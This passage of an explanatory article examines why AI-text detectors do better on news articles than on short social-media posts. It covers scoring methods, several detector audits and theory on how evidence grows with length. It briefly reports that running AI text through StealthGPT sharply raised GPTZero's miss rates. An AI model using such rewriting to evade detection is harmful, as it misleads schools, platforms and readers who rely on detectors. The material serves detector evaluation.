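# Why AI-generated text is detected with different accuracy in news articles and social-media posts: the effects of length and domain

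## What do detectors measure, and how do news articles and posts differ?

AI-text detection means working out from a text alone whether a person or a language model wrote it. A detector is a program that gives each text a score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be AI-generated. Schools want to use detectors to check essays, online shops to check reviews, and researchers to find bots on social media. The same detector is often more accurate on news articles than on short posts, but it is hard to tell why because articles and posts differ in several ways at once.

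Most detection methods exploit the way language models write. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one, on average about three quarters of an English word). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually from among the likeliest, whereas people choose more freely. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, sort the methods into watermarks, statistical measures and trained classifiers. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's developer builds into its output, so this method works only if the developer has added one. The other two methods need no help from the developer.

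### Scores from word probabilities

A zero-shot detector runs the text through a language model, called the scoring model, and computes a statistic from the probabilities it outputs. The detector needs no labelled examples, and the scoring model can be different from the model that wrote the text.

The simplest statistic is the average log-likelihood. Take the sentence "The match ended in a draw" and suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The match" the scoring model gives probability 0.2 to "ended", 0.5 to "in", 0.6 to "a" and 0.6 to "draw". The natural logarithms are −1.61, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.51. Their average is −0.83, and that is the score. Put "brawl" in place of "draw", at probability 0.05, and the last logarithm falls to −3.00 and the average to −1.45. For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$:

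$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Predictable text scores closer to zero, and machine text tends to be somewhat more predictable than human text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, scored 200-token passages with GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and got an average of −3.00 for machine text and −3.46 for human text. The standard deviations were 0.46 and 0.42, so the gap is about as wide as the ordinary spread within each group, and many human passages are more predictable than many machine passages.

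*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of log-likelihood, called the capybara problem. If a user asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain improbable words, just as it would if a person wrote it. The detector scores the answer without the prompt, so those words make the text look human.

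Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models: Falcon-7B, with next-token probabilities $p$, and its chat-tuned version Falcon-7B-Instruct, with probabilities $q$. The score is a ratio:

$$B = \frac{\sum_i \log q_i(x_i)}{\sum_i \sum_v p_i(v)\,\log q_i(v)}$$

The numerator is the log-likelihood of the actual words in the text. The denominator is the log-likelihood we would expect if Falcon-7B had picked the next word at each point in the text. Here, $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary.

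If the last word of the football sentence could only be "draw" (0.6), "tie" (0.35) or "brawl" (0.05), and both models assigned these probabilities, the expected value without the minus signs would be 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.35 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.82. The ratio would be 0.51/0.82 = 0.62 for "draw" and 3.00/0.82, about 3.6, for "brawl". At a position where twenty surnames are equally likely, each has probability 0.05, the same as "brawl", so plain log-likelihood treats them alike. But the expected value there is also 3.00, so the ratio is 1, which reflects the fact that a surname nobody could have guessed is no evidence of a human author.

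A low Binoculars score points to machine text, the reverse of the usual direction, and Hans and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.901. A GPT-4 answer to the capybara request had a log-perplexity (the log-likelihood without its minus sign) of 2.20, well above the average for human text, but its Binoculars score of 0.73 correctly marked it as machine-written. A passage from *Crime and Punishment* scored 2.875/2.906 = 0.99, well within the human range. The US Constitution scored 0.668/0.879 = 0.76, which is wrong as a judgement of authorship, because language models have seen the document so often in training that they have largely memorised it.

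### Scores from labelled examples

A trained detector learns from a set of human texts and a set of AI texts. Its developer usually takes a language model that has already learned English from a large body of unlabelled text (the pretraining corpus), has it output a single number for each text, and adjusts its weights until the number is high for the AI texts and low for the human texts. The developer doesn't specify which features matter, so the detector learns whatever separates the two sets, which can include accidental differences in how the texts were collected.

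Careful dataset builders therefore try to remove incidental differences between human and AI text. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. They asked for replies about as long as the originals, and they replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the imitated user habitually typed them. The real messages were still longer, averaging 156 characters against 136 for the imitations, and had a much higher link density (4.2% against 0.6%).

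The best-known early trained detector is a classifier that OpenAI released on 31 January 2023, fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that it caught 26% of AI-written texts in a hard test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI called it "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, and the web demo required at least that many. That is about 150 to 250 words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*. The average message in the Reddit and Telegram collection is less than a sixth of that minimum. OpenAI treated unfamiliar text as a separate problem from length, warning that the classifier could be extremely confident and wrong on texts very different from its training data. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

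### Counting the errors

A detector labels a text AI-generated if the text's score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts labeled AI-generated, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts labeled AI-generated. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Hans and colleagues tested the bottom half of the Binoculars ratio, on its own, as a detector of AI-written student essays. Scaled to 1,000 texts of each kind, the result at a 1% FPR looks like this:

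| | Labelled AI-generated | Labelled human | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-generated essays | 380 | 620 | TPR = 38% |
| 1,000 human-written essays | 10 | 990 | FPR = 1% |

The detector performed poorly on these essays, missing 62% of the AI-generated ones, despite a high AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. A value of 0.5 means the detector is guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

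The two figures are compatible because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use in practice. As an extreme case, suppose eleven of 1,000 human texts score above every AI text, and the other 989 score below every AI text. The AUROC is then 0.989. But a 1% FPR allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must be above the score of at least one of those eleven texts, where the detector catches no AI text. Milder versions occur in real data. On a set of short stories, the same half-Binoculars detector had an AUROC of 0.94, almost the same as on essays, but its TPR at 1% FPR was 59% instead of 38%.

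Low false-positive rates matter most where AI text is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-generated, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half the essays were AI-generated, the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time. The AUROC alone does not show a detector's false-positive rate or how often its flags are right, and many of the published comparisons between articles and posts report only the AUROC.

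### Domain, register and formality

*What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) calls "domain" an overloaded term because researchers have used it for topic, genre, style and medium, sometimes all together. For comparing detectors, it is enough to define a domain as a source or kind of text, such as news, product reviews or social-media posts.

Register is a more specific term. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in defining it as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) distinguishes it from dialect, which depends on the speaker. For example, a reporter who files a court story and then posts a joke about the judge changes register but keeps the same dialect.

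Formality is one aspect of register, which Biber describes along several dimensions, and it has no agreed definition. In *Formality of Language*, Heylighen and Dewaele (1999) link its deeper sense to avoiding ambiguity. They also measure it by counting parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. In a table from Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), newspapers score highest, at 68.1, and nouns make up 26% of their words. Scientific writing scores 65.7, novels 52.5 and speech between 39 and 44. Other researchers judge formality by surface features. The labelling rules in *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) place sentences with slang, emoji or misspellings on the lowest of three levels, those with contractions and direct address on the middle level, and those with hedges, nominalisations (nouns made from verbs, like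 "approval") and passives on the highest.

Readers tend to perceive longer texts as more formal, according to *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021). Human ratings of formality may therefore partly reflect length, which would make the two harder to separate.

### An article beside a post

Consider an invented example in which a news article and a social-media post both discuss a bus fare increase. The article might begin, "The city council approved a 4% increase in bus fares on Tuesday, citing higher fuel costs," and continue for about 430 more words. The entire post might be "lol they raised the fare AGAIN 😭 whos even riding this thing".

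The news articles in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of detectors by Jabarian and Imas (2025), averaged 460 words. That is about fifteen times the length of the 156-character messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected, which come to roughly 30 words. In *MultiSocial*, a benchmark built from five social platforms, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) describe news as typically long, formal and carefully checked for grammar, while posts are full of slang, emoticons and hashtags and often ignore grammar rules.

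| | News article | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 460 words | often under 50 words |
| Register | formal, noun-heavy | informal, with slang, emoji and links |
| Editing | trained writers, checked copy | usually none, so misspellings stay in |
| Topic | public events, explained from the start | anything, often a reply to something unseen |
| Presence in training corpora | standard material for decades | later and patchier |

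The difference in each row could lower a detector's accuracy by itself. Length matters because a single word changes the average of a short text more. Swapping "draw" for "brawl" moved the average of a four-token text by 0.62, but the same swap in a 600-token article would move it by 0.004. Topic could matter through the capybara problem, because the message a reply answers is its prompt, and the detector usually doesn't see that message. This is a plausible inference, not a measured effect.

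Editing may affect detection less than expected. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays by learners of English before and after grammar correction, and it classified 99.67% correctly in both versions. However, those essays were all human-written and much longer than a post, and learners' grammar mistakes differ from slang.

Familiarity with the kind of text also matters for software other than detectors. Plank tested software that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, after training it on the *Wall Street Journal*. Her best version was 98% accurate on held-out text from that newspaper but 67% accurate on one sample of tweets, in which about half the words had never occurred in the training text. Because the software labels individual words, the shortness of tweets can hardly explain such a large drop. On a second sample of tweets, with far fewer unknown words, accuracy was 92%.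 Social-media posts evidently vary widely, so a result for one collection may not hold for another.

Comparing articles with posts cannot show which of these differences makes detectors less accurate on posts, because every row of the table changes at once. Length determines how many pieces of evidence a detector can add up into a score. Domain, which covers the other rows, determines how much each piece is worth and where the threshold should be. The distinction matters in practice because a detector with too little evidence needs more text, which retraining cannot supply, whereas a detector whose threshold was set on news articles may need only a new threshold.

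## How large is the accuracy gap between news articles and posts?

The accuracy gap between news articles and short texts ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending on the detector, and some detectors are more accurate on the short texts. The most direct figures come from an audit by Jabarian and Imas, first released in August 2025. They tested four detectors on each of six kinds of text, including news articles and product reviews.

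### News articles and product reviews

The audit starts from 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage from a prompt giving a topic and a target word count. The human-written news articles average 460 words and the human-written Amazon reviews 80. The AI versions have similar averages, so average length is little help in telling human from AI text within a genre. The Amazon reviews are a stand-in for social-media posts, which are also short, informal and usually unedited.

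Three of the detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, are commercial products. The fourth is free and much older. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to recognise GPT-2's output, and it predates the classifier OpenAI released in 2023.

For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The error rates below use that threshold. The share of missed AI texts and the AUROC are averages over the four AI models.

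| Detector | FPR, news | FPR, Amazon | AI texts missed, news | AI texts missed, Amazon | AUROC, news | AUROC, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.991 | 0.972 |
| RoBERTa | 77.8% | 30.6% | 10.3% | 33.6% | 0.432 | 0.719 |

Pangram, the best of the four, is only slightly less accurate on the reviews than on news. Its false-positive rate is about six times as high on the reviews, but that rate, 0.5%, comes from a single false positive in 200 reviews. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to nearly 3%. The audit therefore rules out a large gap for Pangram on this kind of text, but it is too small to distinguish a gap of two percentage points from no gap.

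GPTZero's gap is clearer, and its size depends on the measure. GPTZero misses more than four times as many AI reviews as AI articles, but with equal numbers of human and AI texts, its overall accuracy falls only from about 99% on articles to 97% on reviews.

The RoBERTa detector does worse on news than on Amazon reviews, the opposite of the expected order. On news its AUROC is below 0.5 for all four AI models (0.40 to 0.47), which means that an AI article usually gets a lower score than a human one. On reviews it is above 0.6 for all four. Even at its best threshold for news, the detector flags 78% of the human articles, although the audit's text gives its false-positive rates as 30% to 69% across all genres. A likely reason for the low scores of AI articles is that the detector was trained to recognise GPT-2, and an article by a 2025 model may resemble GPT-2's output less than ordinary journalism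 does. The detector is useless on news and poor on reviews, so not all detectors do better on articles.

### What the audit's thresholds and texts leave out

These error rates are best cases, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same texts they then tested. They also gave each genre its own threshold. Pangram's threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.236 for news, 0.0077 for Amazon reviews and 0.0021 for restaurant reviews. An AI-written Amazon review that scores 0.01 is therefore caught, while an AI-written article with the same score is missed.

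The gap would probably be wider on a website that applied one threshold to all text. Gemini's news articles scored on average 0.99 higher than human articles on Pangram's scale, but its restaurant reviews scored only 0.80 higher than human reviews. The AUROC for those reviews is still 0.998, so Pangram ranks nearly all of them above the human ones. But some of Gemini's reviews have low scores, and a threshold in the middle of the scale would miss them.

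Using one threshold for every genre can also make detection less accurate on long texts. With the threshold at 0.5, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. Many of the missed texts were probably novel excerpts, since Claude's excerpts scored on average only 0.42 higher than human ones, compared with a difference of 0.90 for Amazon reviews. The novel excerpts were the longest texts in the audit, at nearly 1,000 words. With a threshold of 0.0032 for novels, OriginalityAI missed 0.2% of Claude's excerpts.

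The AI reviews may also have been unusually easy to spot. Jabarian and Imas tried to match the human and AI texts in readability as well as length, but the readability match is poor. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs, the human Amazon reviews average 7.4 and the AI versions average between 9.6 and 14.1, depending on the model. For news, the human average is 11.0 and the AI averages range from 12.9 to 16.5. The printed prompt asked the models to be "clear and human-like" but didn't ask them to write like a customer. A spammer who asked for a sloppy review would get something closer to the real ones, so the audit may understate the gap for AI text that imitates the human writing around it.

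In a harder test from the same audit, Jabarian and Imas ran every AI text through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors, while keeping the topics and genres the same. GPTZero then missed 47% of the AI news articles and 66% of the AI Amazon reviews, so its gap grew from 2.5 to 19 percentage points. Pangram missed 2.4% of the articles and 3.5% of the reviews. In the main comparison, the detectors are almost perfect on both kinds of text, which leaves little room for a gap to appear.

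### Passages under 50 words

An 80-word review is still longer than most posts. Jabarian and Imas therefore looked separately at passages under 50 words, which make up 8% of their collection. They left out OriginalityAI because it returned a length error for some of them.

| Amazon reviews | GPTZero, all | GPTZero, under 50 words | Pangram, all | Pangram, under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
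| AI texts missed | 3.3% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| AUROC | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

GPTZero misses more than twice as many of the very short reviews, while Pangram still catches over 99% of them. GPTZero also misses 7.3% of AI blog posts under 50 words, compared with 2.4% of all AI blog posts. These comparisons are useful because they vary length within one genre. However, the samples are small. The published rates imply 67 short Amazon reviews and 58 short blog posts, so one extra error changes a rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

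The results for very short news are based on too few texts to be useful. Every miss rate in that group is a multiple of one ninth, so it seems to contain only nine human texts and nine AI versions from each model. GPTZero missed four of the nine texts by Claude Opus 4 and none of the nine by Claude Sonnet 4. Pangram missed two of the Opus 4 texts and none of the Sonnet 4 texts. Different results on two or three texts could reverse the apparent finding that short news is harder to judge than short reviews.

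Some of the short AI texts are also odd. In one that Jabarian and Imas print, Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to make a joke about people with dwarfism and offers other wordplay instead. A chatbot's refusal is easy to recognise as machine text at any length. If the collection contains more refusals, the detectors' measured accuracy on very short passages is somewhat inflated.

### Posts from five platforms

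MultiSocial, a benchmark by Macko and colleagues, allows a comparison with actual posts. It contains 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. People wrote about 58,000 of them, nearly all before 2022, and these average 13 words. Seven language models produced the rest by paraphrasing the human posts three times, because a single paraphrase stays too close to the original.

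Macko and colleagues ran 17 detectors on these posts and then on news articles in the same languages, with AI versions from the same models (except Gemini, which they left out of the news test). Seven of the detectors were trained on MultiSocial. The other ten were not, so their results are a fairer guide to how accurately off-the-shelf detectors classify the two kinds of text.

| Detector | Type | AUROC, posts | AUROC, news |
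|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| LLM-Deviation | zero-shot | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| DetectLLM-LRR | zero-shot | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| S5 | zero-shot | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| BLOOMZ-3b-mixed | trained | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT-Detector-RoBERTa-Chinese | trained | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| ruRoBERTa-ruatd | trained | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Longformer Detector | trained | 0.46 | 0.62 |
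| RoBERTa-large OpenAI | trained | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Five of the ten detectors do better on news and five do better on posts. Averaged over all ten, the AUROC is 0.65 on posts and 0.64 on news, so there is almost no overall gap. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, the two best on news, show the expected gap, with AUROCs 0.11 and 0.07 higher on news than on posts. LLM-Deviation does better on posts, so which domain appears harder depends on which detectors a study tests.

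The detector in the last row is a larger version of the OpenAI RoBERTa tool that showed a reversal in the Jabarian and Imas audit. Here it does better on news than on posts. The two studies differ in languages and AI models, and on English posts alone the detector's AUROC is 0.52 instead of 0.35. The reversal evidently depends on the texts tested and is not a fixed property of the tool.

The direction of the gap can depend on the measure. Macko and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on training data, then computed macro F1, the average of the detector's F1 scores for human and AI texts. Each F1 score combines how often that label is correct with the share of texts of that kind the detector finds. By this measure, all five zero-shot detectors do better on news than on posts. LLM-Deviation scores 0.25 on posts and 0.36 on news, although its AUROC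 is lower on news. Part of this increase could come from a different ratio of AI to human texts, which affects F1 but not AUROC.

Detection accuracy varies as much among platforms as it does between posts and news. The five zero-shot detectors average an AUROC of 0.88 on Discord and 0.69 on Gab. Length does not explain this gap, because Discord messages are the shortest in the collection, with a median of 9 words, compared with 18 for Twitter and WhatsApp. Macko and colleagues speculate that Gab's insults and hate speech make its posts harder to classify, but they did not test this.

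The seven detectors trained on MultiSocial posts reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98 on posts they had not seen. Texts of 13 words therefore contain enough evidence to rank most AI posts above human ones, at least when the detector's training data covers the same platforms and most of the same models.

### Length and accuracy on AIGTBench

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed a reliable detector to measure how much of social media is AI-written. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, they compared 14 detectors on a dataset they built, AIGTBench. It combines public collections with posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit, and includes AI texts from 12 language models. Plain log-likelihood classified 73% of the texts correctly and GPTZero 93%. The most accurate detector, at 97.9%, was OSM-Det, which they fine-tuned on AIGTBench.

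OSM-Det's accuracy was about 94% on texts under 150 characters (roughly 25 to 30 words) and above 98% on longer ones, with further gains as length increased. The error rate was therefore at least three times as high on the shortest texts. However, Sun and colleagues also write that they removed texts under 150 characters from AIGTBench. Either some remained or the researchers measured accuracy before removing them, and in both cases it is unclear what those short texts were. They may have come mostly from particular sources or AI models, in which case length alone would not explain the lower accuracy.

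OSM-Det correctly classified 99.5% of the Medium texts, 99.9% of the Quora texts and 98.4% of the Reddit texts. The gap between Medium and Reddit also looks like a length effect, since Medium hosts full-length articles and Reddit mostly comments. Length may not explain the whole pattern, because accuracy was slightly higher on Quora answers than on Medium articles, and the AI texts were generated differently. For Medium, the models polished articles or expanded summaries, while for Quora and Reddit they polished posts or answered questions directly.

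OSM-Det's overall accuracy, near 98%, was too low to measure AI-written comments reliably on Reddit. It flagged about 1.3% of Reddit comments in the months before ChatGPT appeared, when very few can have been AI-written, and 2.45% in July 2024. If its false-positive rate stayed the same, more than half of the July 2024 flags were false alarms. On Medium, the flagged share rose from 1.8% to 37%, so false positives at the earlier rate would make up only about 5% of the later flags.

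### False alarms on social-media comments

AIGTBench contains social-media text, so OSM-Det was trained on material much like its test texts. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) tested detectors without this advantage. They used Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when almost nobody was posting AI-written comments, so nearly every comment flagged as AI-written is a false positive. The Reddit comments come from two political forums and r/BlackPeopleTwitter, and the YouTube comments come from news videos by CNN, MSNBC and Fox News.

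| Detector | How it works | Human comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | has a language model rewrite the text and counts the changes | 9% to 18% |
| Ghostbuster | combines word probabilities from weaker language models | 13% to 21% |
| Binoculars | compares the probabilities of two related models | 15% to 21% |
| RADAR | learned by competing against a paraphrasing model | 40% to 73% |

Each row gives the range across forums and channels, except that the Binoculars figures cover only Reddit. The detectors did much worse here than on the texts their developers used. Dutta and colleagues tuned RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to a 1% false-positive rate on the detectors' original test data, but the rate on comments was at least eight times as high. Binoculars wrongly flagged only 0.33% of the learners' essays that Hans and colleagues tried, but 15% of the comments on the Democratic forum and 21%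 of those on r/BlackPeopleTwitter.

Dutta and colleagues included only comments with more than 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because the false-positive rate was even higher on tweets and similar short texts. They give no figures for these shorter texts. Most posts in MultiSocial would have been too short to include.

The audit does not show how the detectors would do on news articles from 2019, and it includes none of the commercial products that did well in Jabarian and Imas's tests.

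### Detectors on published news

The largest study of news covers articles whose true authorship is unknown. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing. Several members of the team work at Pangram Labs, which makes the detector.

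As a check, GPTZero was run on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human and 500 it had labeled AI-generated. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the 1,000 articles. Agreement was 98.4% for the articles Pangram labeled human but only 78.4% for those it labeled AI-generated.

GPTZero rejected more than a fifth of the newspaper articles that Pangram flagged as AI-written. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since both detectors could be wrong about the same article. But GPTZero missed fewer than 1% of AI news articles in the Jabarian and Imas audit, so it should have confirmed nearly all of Pangram's flags if the newspaper articles were equally clear cases. Russell and colleagues suspect that the two products treat partly AI-written text differently. This is plausible because journalists edit chatbot output, whereas every AI text in the audit came straight from a model.

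False alarms by Pangram are a less likely explanation. At the audit's false-positive rate of 0.08%, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be false. That rate comes from only 300 articles, but even at a rate of 1%, about one flag in ten would be false. On Reddit, where AI text seems to be rarer, more than half of OSM-Det's flags were false by the estimate above.

None of these studies measures the gap for models released in 2026. The newest AI texts with known authorship are in the Jabarian and Imas audit and come from models of early to mid 2025. In their 2026 audit, Dutta and colleagues calculated false-positive rates from human comments alone. Jabarian and Imas expect detector performance to keep changing as models and evasion tools improve, and recommend regular audits.

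### Genre and length change together

These results do not measure the effect of length, as the six genres in the Jabarian and Imas audit show when arranged from shortest to longest. The AUROCs are again averages over the four AI models.

| Genre | Average words (human) | GPTZero AUROC | RoBERTa AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.972 | 0.719 |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.975 | 0.594 |
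| Blog posts | 199 | 0.986 | 0.570 |
| News articles | 460 | 0.991 | 0.432 |
| Résumés | 790 | 1.000 | 0.441 |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

GPTZero's scores rise almost steadily as the texts get longer, while RoBERTa's scores on the same passages fall from Amazon reviews to news and then recover for novels. Genre changes along with length in each row of the table, so either could explain these patterns. GPTZero may do well on résumés because they are long or because they follow a formula, and RoBERTa may fail on news because of its length or because of the way journalists write.

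The other collections have the same problem. Macko and colleagues cut their posts off at 200 words, so none is as long as the average news article in the audit. Only the nine very short news texts could be compared with short reviews, and nine is too few. GPTZero missed Amazon reviews more often when they were under 50 words, which suggests that length matters within a genre, though very short reviews may also differ from longer ones in content and style. Measuring how much of the gap between articles and reviews is due to length would require comparing articles and reviews of the same length.

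## Why does more text make detection easier?

More text makes detection easier because a detector can combine evidence from more words. A single word is almost no evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but several hundred words that are each slightly more likely in machine-written text can together be strong evidence. Probability theory predicts how accuracy should grow with length, and researchers can test the prediction by measuring accuracy on texts of the same kind but different lengths.

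### The best any detector can do

Many texts could have come from either a person or a language model, and even a perfect detector has to guess at those. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sources are. If a person writes the text $x$ with probability $P_H(x)$ and a model writes it with probability $P_A(x)$, then

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_A(x) - P_H(x)| = 1 - \sum_x \min\{P_A(x), P_H(x)\}$$

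The last sum is the overlap between the two sources. TV is 0 when people write every text as often as the model does, and 1 when people and the model never write the same text.

As an invented example, suppose that every reply to a holiday photo is one of three words.

| Reply | Probability if human | Probability if AI |
|---|---|---|
| "lol" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "nice" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "wonderful" | 0.2 | 0.3 |

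The overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so TV is 0.1. The best possible detector labels "wonderful" AI-generated and "lol" human, and guesses at random for "nice". If half the replies are AI-generated, it mislabels 45% of all replies. Schnell gives the general rule that, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV).

TV also limits how many AI texts a detector can catch without flagging human ones. At any threshold, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts catches at most 11% of AI texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this limit to derive a ceiling for the AUROC. Averaging the highest possible true-positive rate over all false-positive rates gives

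$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. The best achievable value can be lower than the ceiling, as with the three one-word replies, where it is 0.565. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection could become harder as language models imitate people more closely, because TV would shrink.

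### How evidence accumulates

That conclusion holds for a fixed amount of text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that even a small difference between two sources can be detected with enough samples, where a sample is a sentence or a whole text. If the samples are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of $n$ samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

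Suppose the photo replies get longer, and people and the model choose each word independently with the probabilities in the table. Each word is still as weak a clue as before, but TV rises from 0.1 to 0.15 for two-word replies. A normal approximation puts the lowest possible error rate at about 10% for 100-word replies and below 1% for 400-word replies.

Chakraborty and colleagues' main theorem gives the number of samples that the best possible detector needs to reach a chosen AUROC:

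$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\text{AUROC}}\right)$$

Here TV is the distance for a single sample, and Ω means that $n$ grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor. Because the theorem leaves that constant unspecified, it gives no actual number of sentences, but it does show that halving TV quadruples the number. The total evidence grows in proportion to $n$, while its random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of evidence to noise therefore grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so a difference half as large needs four times as many samples to be equally detectable.

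The inverse-square rule fits small differences spread over many texts, as in the photo replies. It overestimates how much text is needed if a model sometimes writes something that no person would, such as a chatbot's refusal. Suppose 10% of a model's sentences were like this and the rest were indistinguishable from human ones. TV would again be 0.1, but 20 independent sentences would include at least one such sentence 88% of the time. Halving TV would then only double the number of sentences needed.

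Real sentences are not independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem allows for this. They divide a text into $L$ topics, where topic $j$ has $c_j$ sentences and $\rho_j$ measures how strongly each sentence depends on the earlier ones. If $A$ is the expression in brackets above, the requirement becomes

$$n = \Omega\left(A + B + \sqrt{AB}\right), \qquad B = \frac{1}{\text{TV}}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(c_j - 1)\,\rho_j$$

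When sentences are independent, $B$ is zero and the result reduces to the first theorem. A detector needs more text if the sentences depend on each other. For example, a post that makes the same point in ten sentences provides less evidence than ten sentences on different subjects.

If the two sources are identical, TV stays at zero and no amount of text can separate them. Schnell notes that even when they differ, extra text may not help an ideal detector. It cannot hurt either, because the detector could ignore it. For example, if a person and a chatbot each write one sentence and then paste in the same 200 words of song lyrics, the lyrics add no evidence of which source wrote the post. The error approaches zero only if the added text keeps differing between the two sources.

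An actual detector can even become less accurate with more text. If it tends to score human writing as more AI-like than AI writing for some kinds of text, as OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector did for news in the Jabarian and Imas audit, longer texts can make its errors more consistent.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how length affects detection, using news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs, and AI versions of both from models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2. As the passages got longer, the AUROC of two OpenAI RoBERTa detectors and of ZeroGPT, an online tool, rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered accuracy by about 15%, but accuracy still rose with length. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. These results agree with the theory, but the generators are several years old, so the numbers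 are mainly of historical interest.

In another test, they estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from the word sequences in human and GPT-2 passages. It rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six words. The small sample (500 human passages from each source) probably explains part of that rise. Most six-word sequences occur only once in so little text, so two sets of passages would look almost completely different even if the same person had written both.

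### How many tokens a detector needs

The theorems describe an ideal detector and are stated in numbers of sentences or texts. Janga and Zhan derived a formula in tokens for a simpler class of detectors, those whose score is an average of one value per token, such as the token's log-likelihood.

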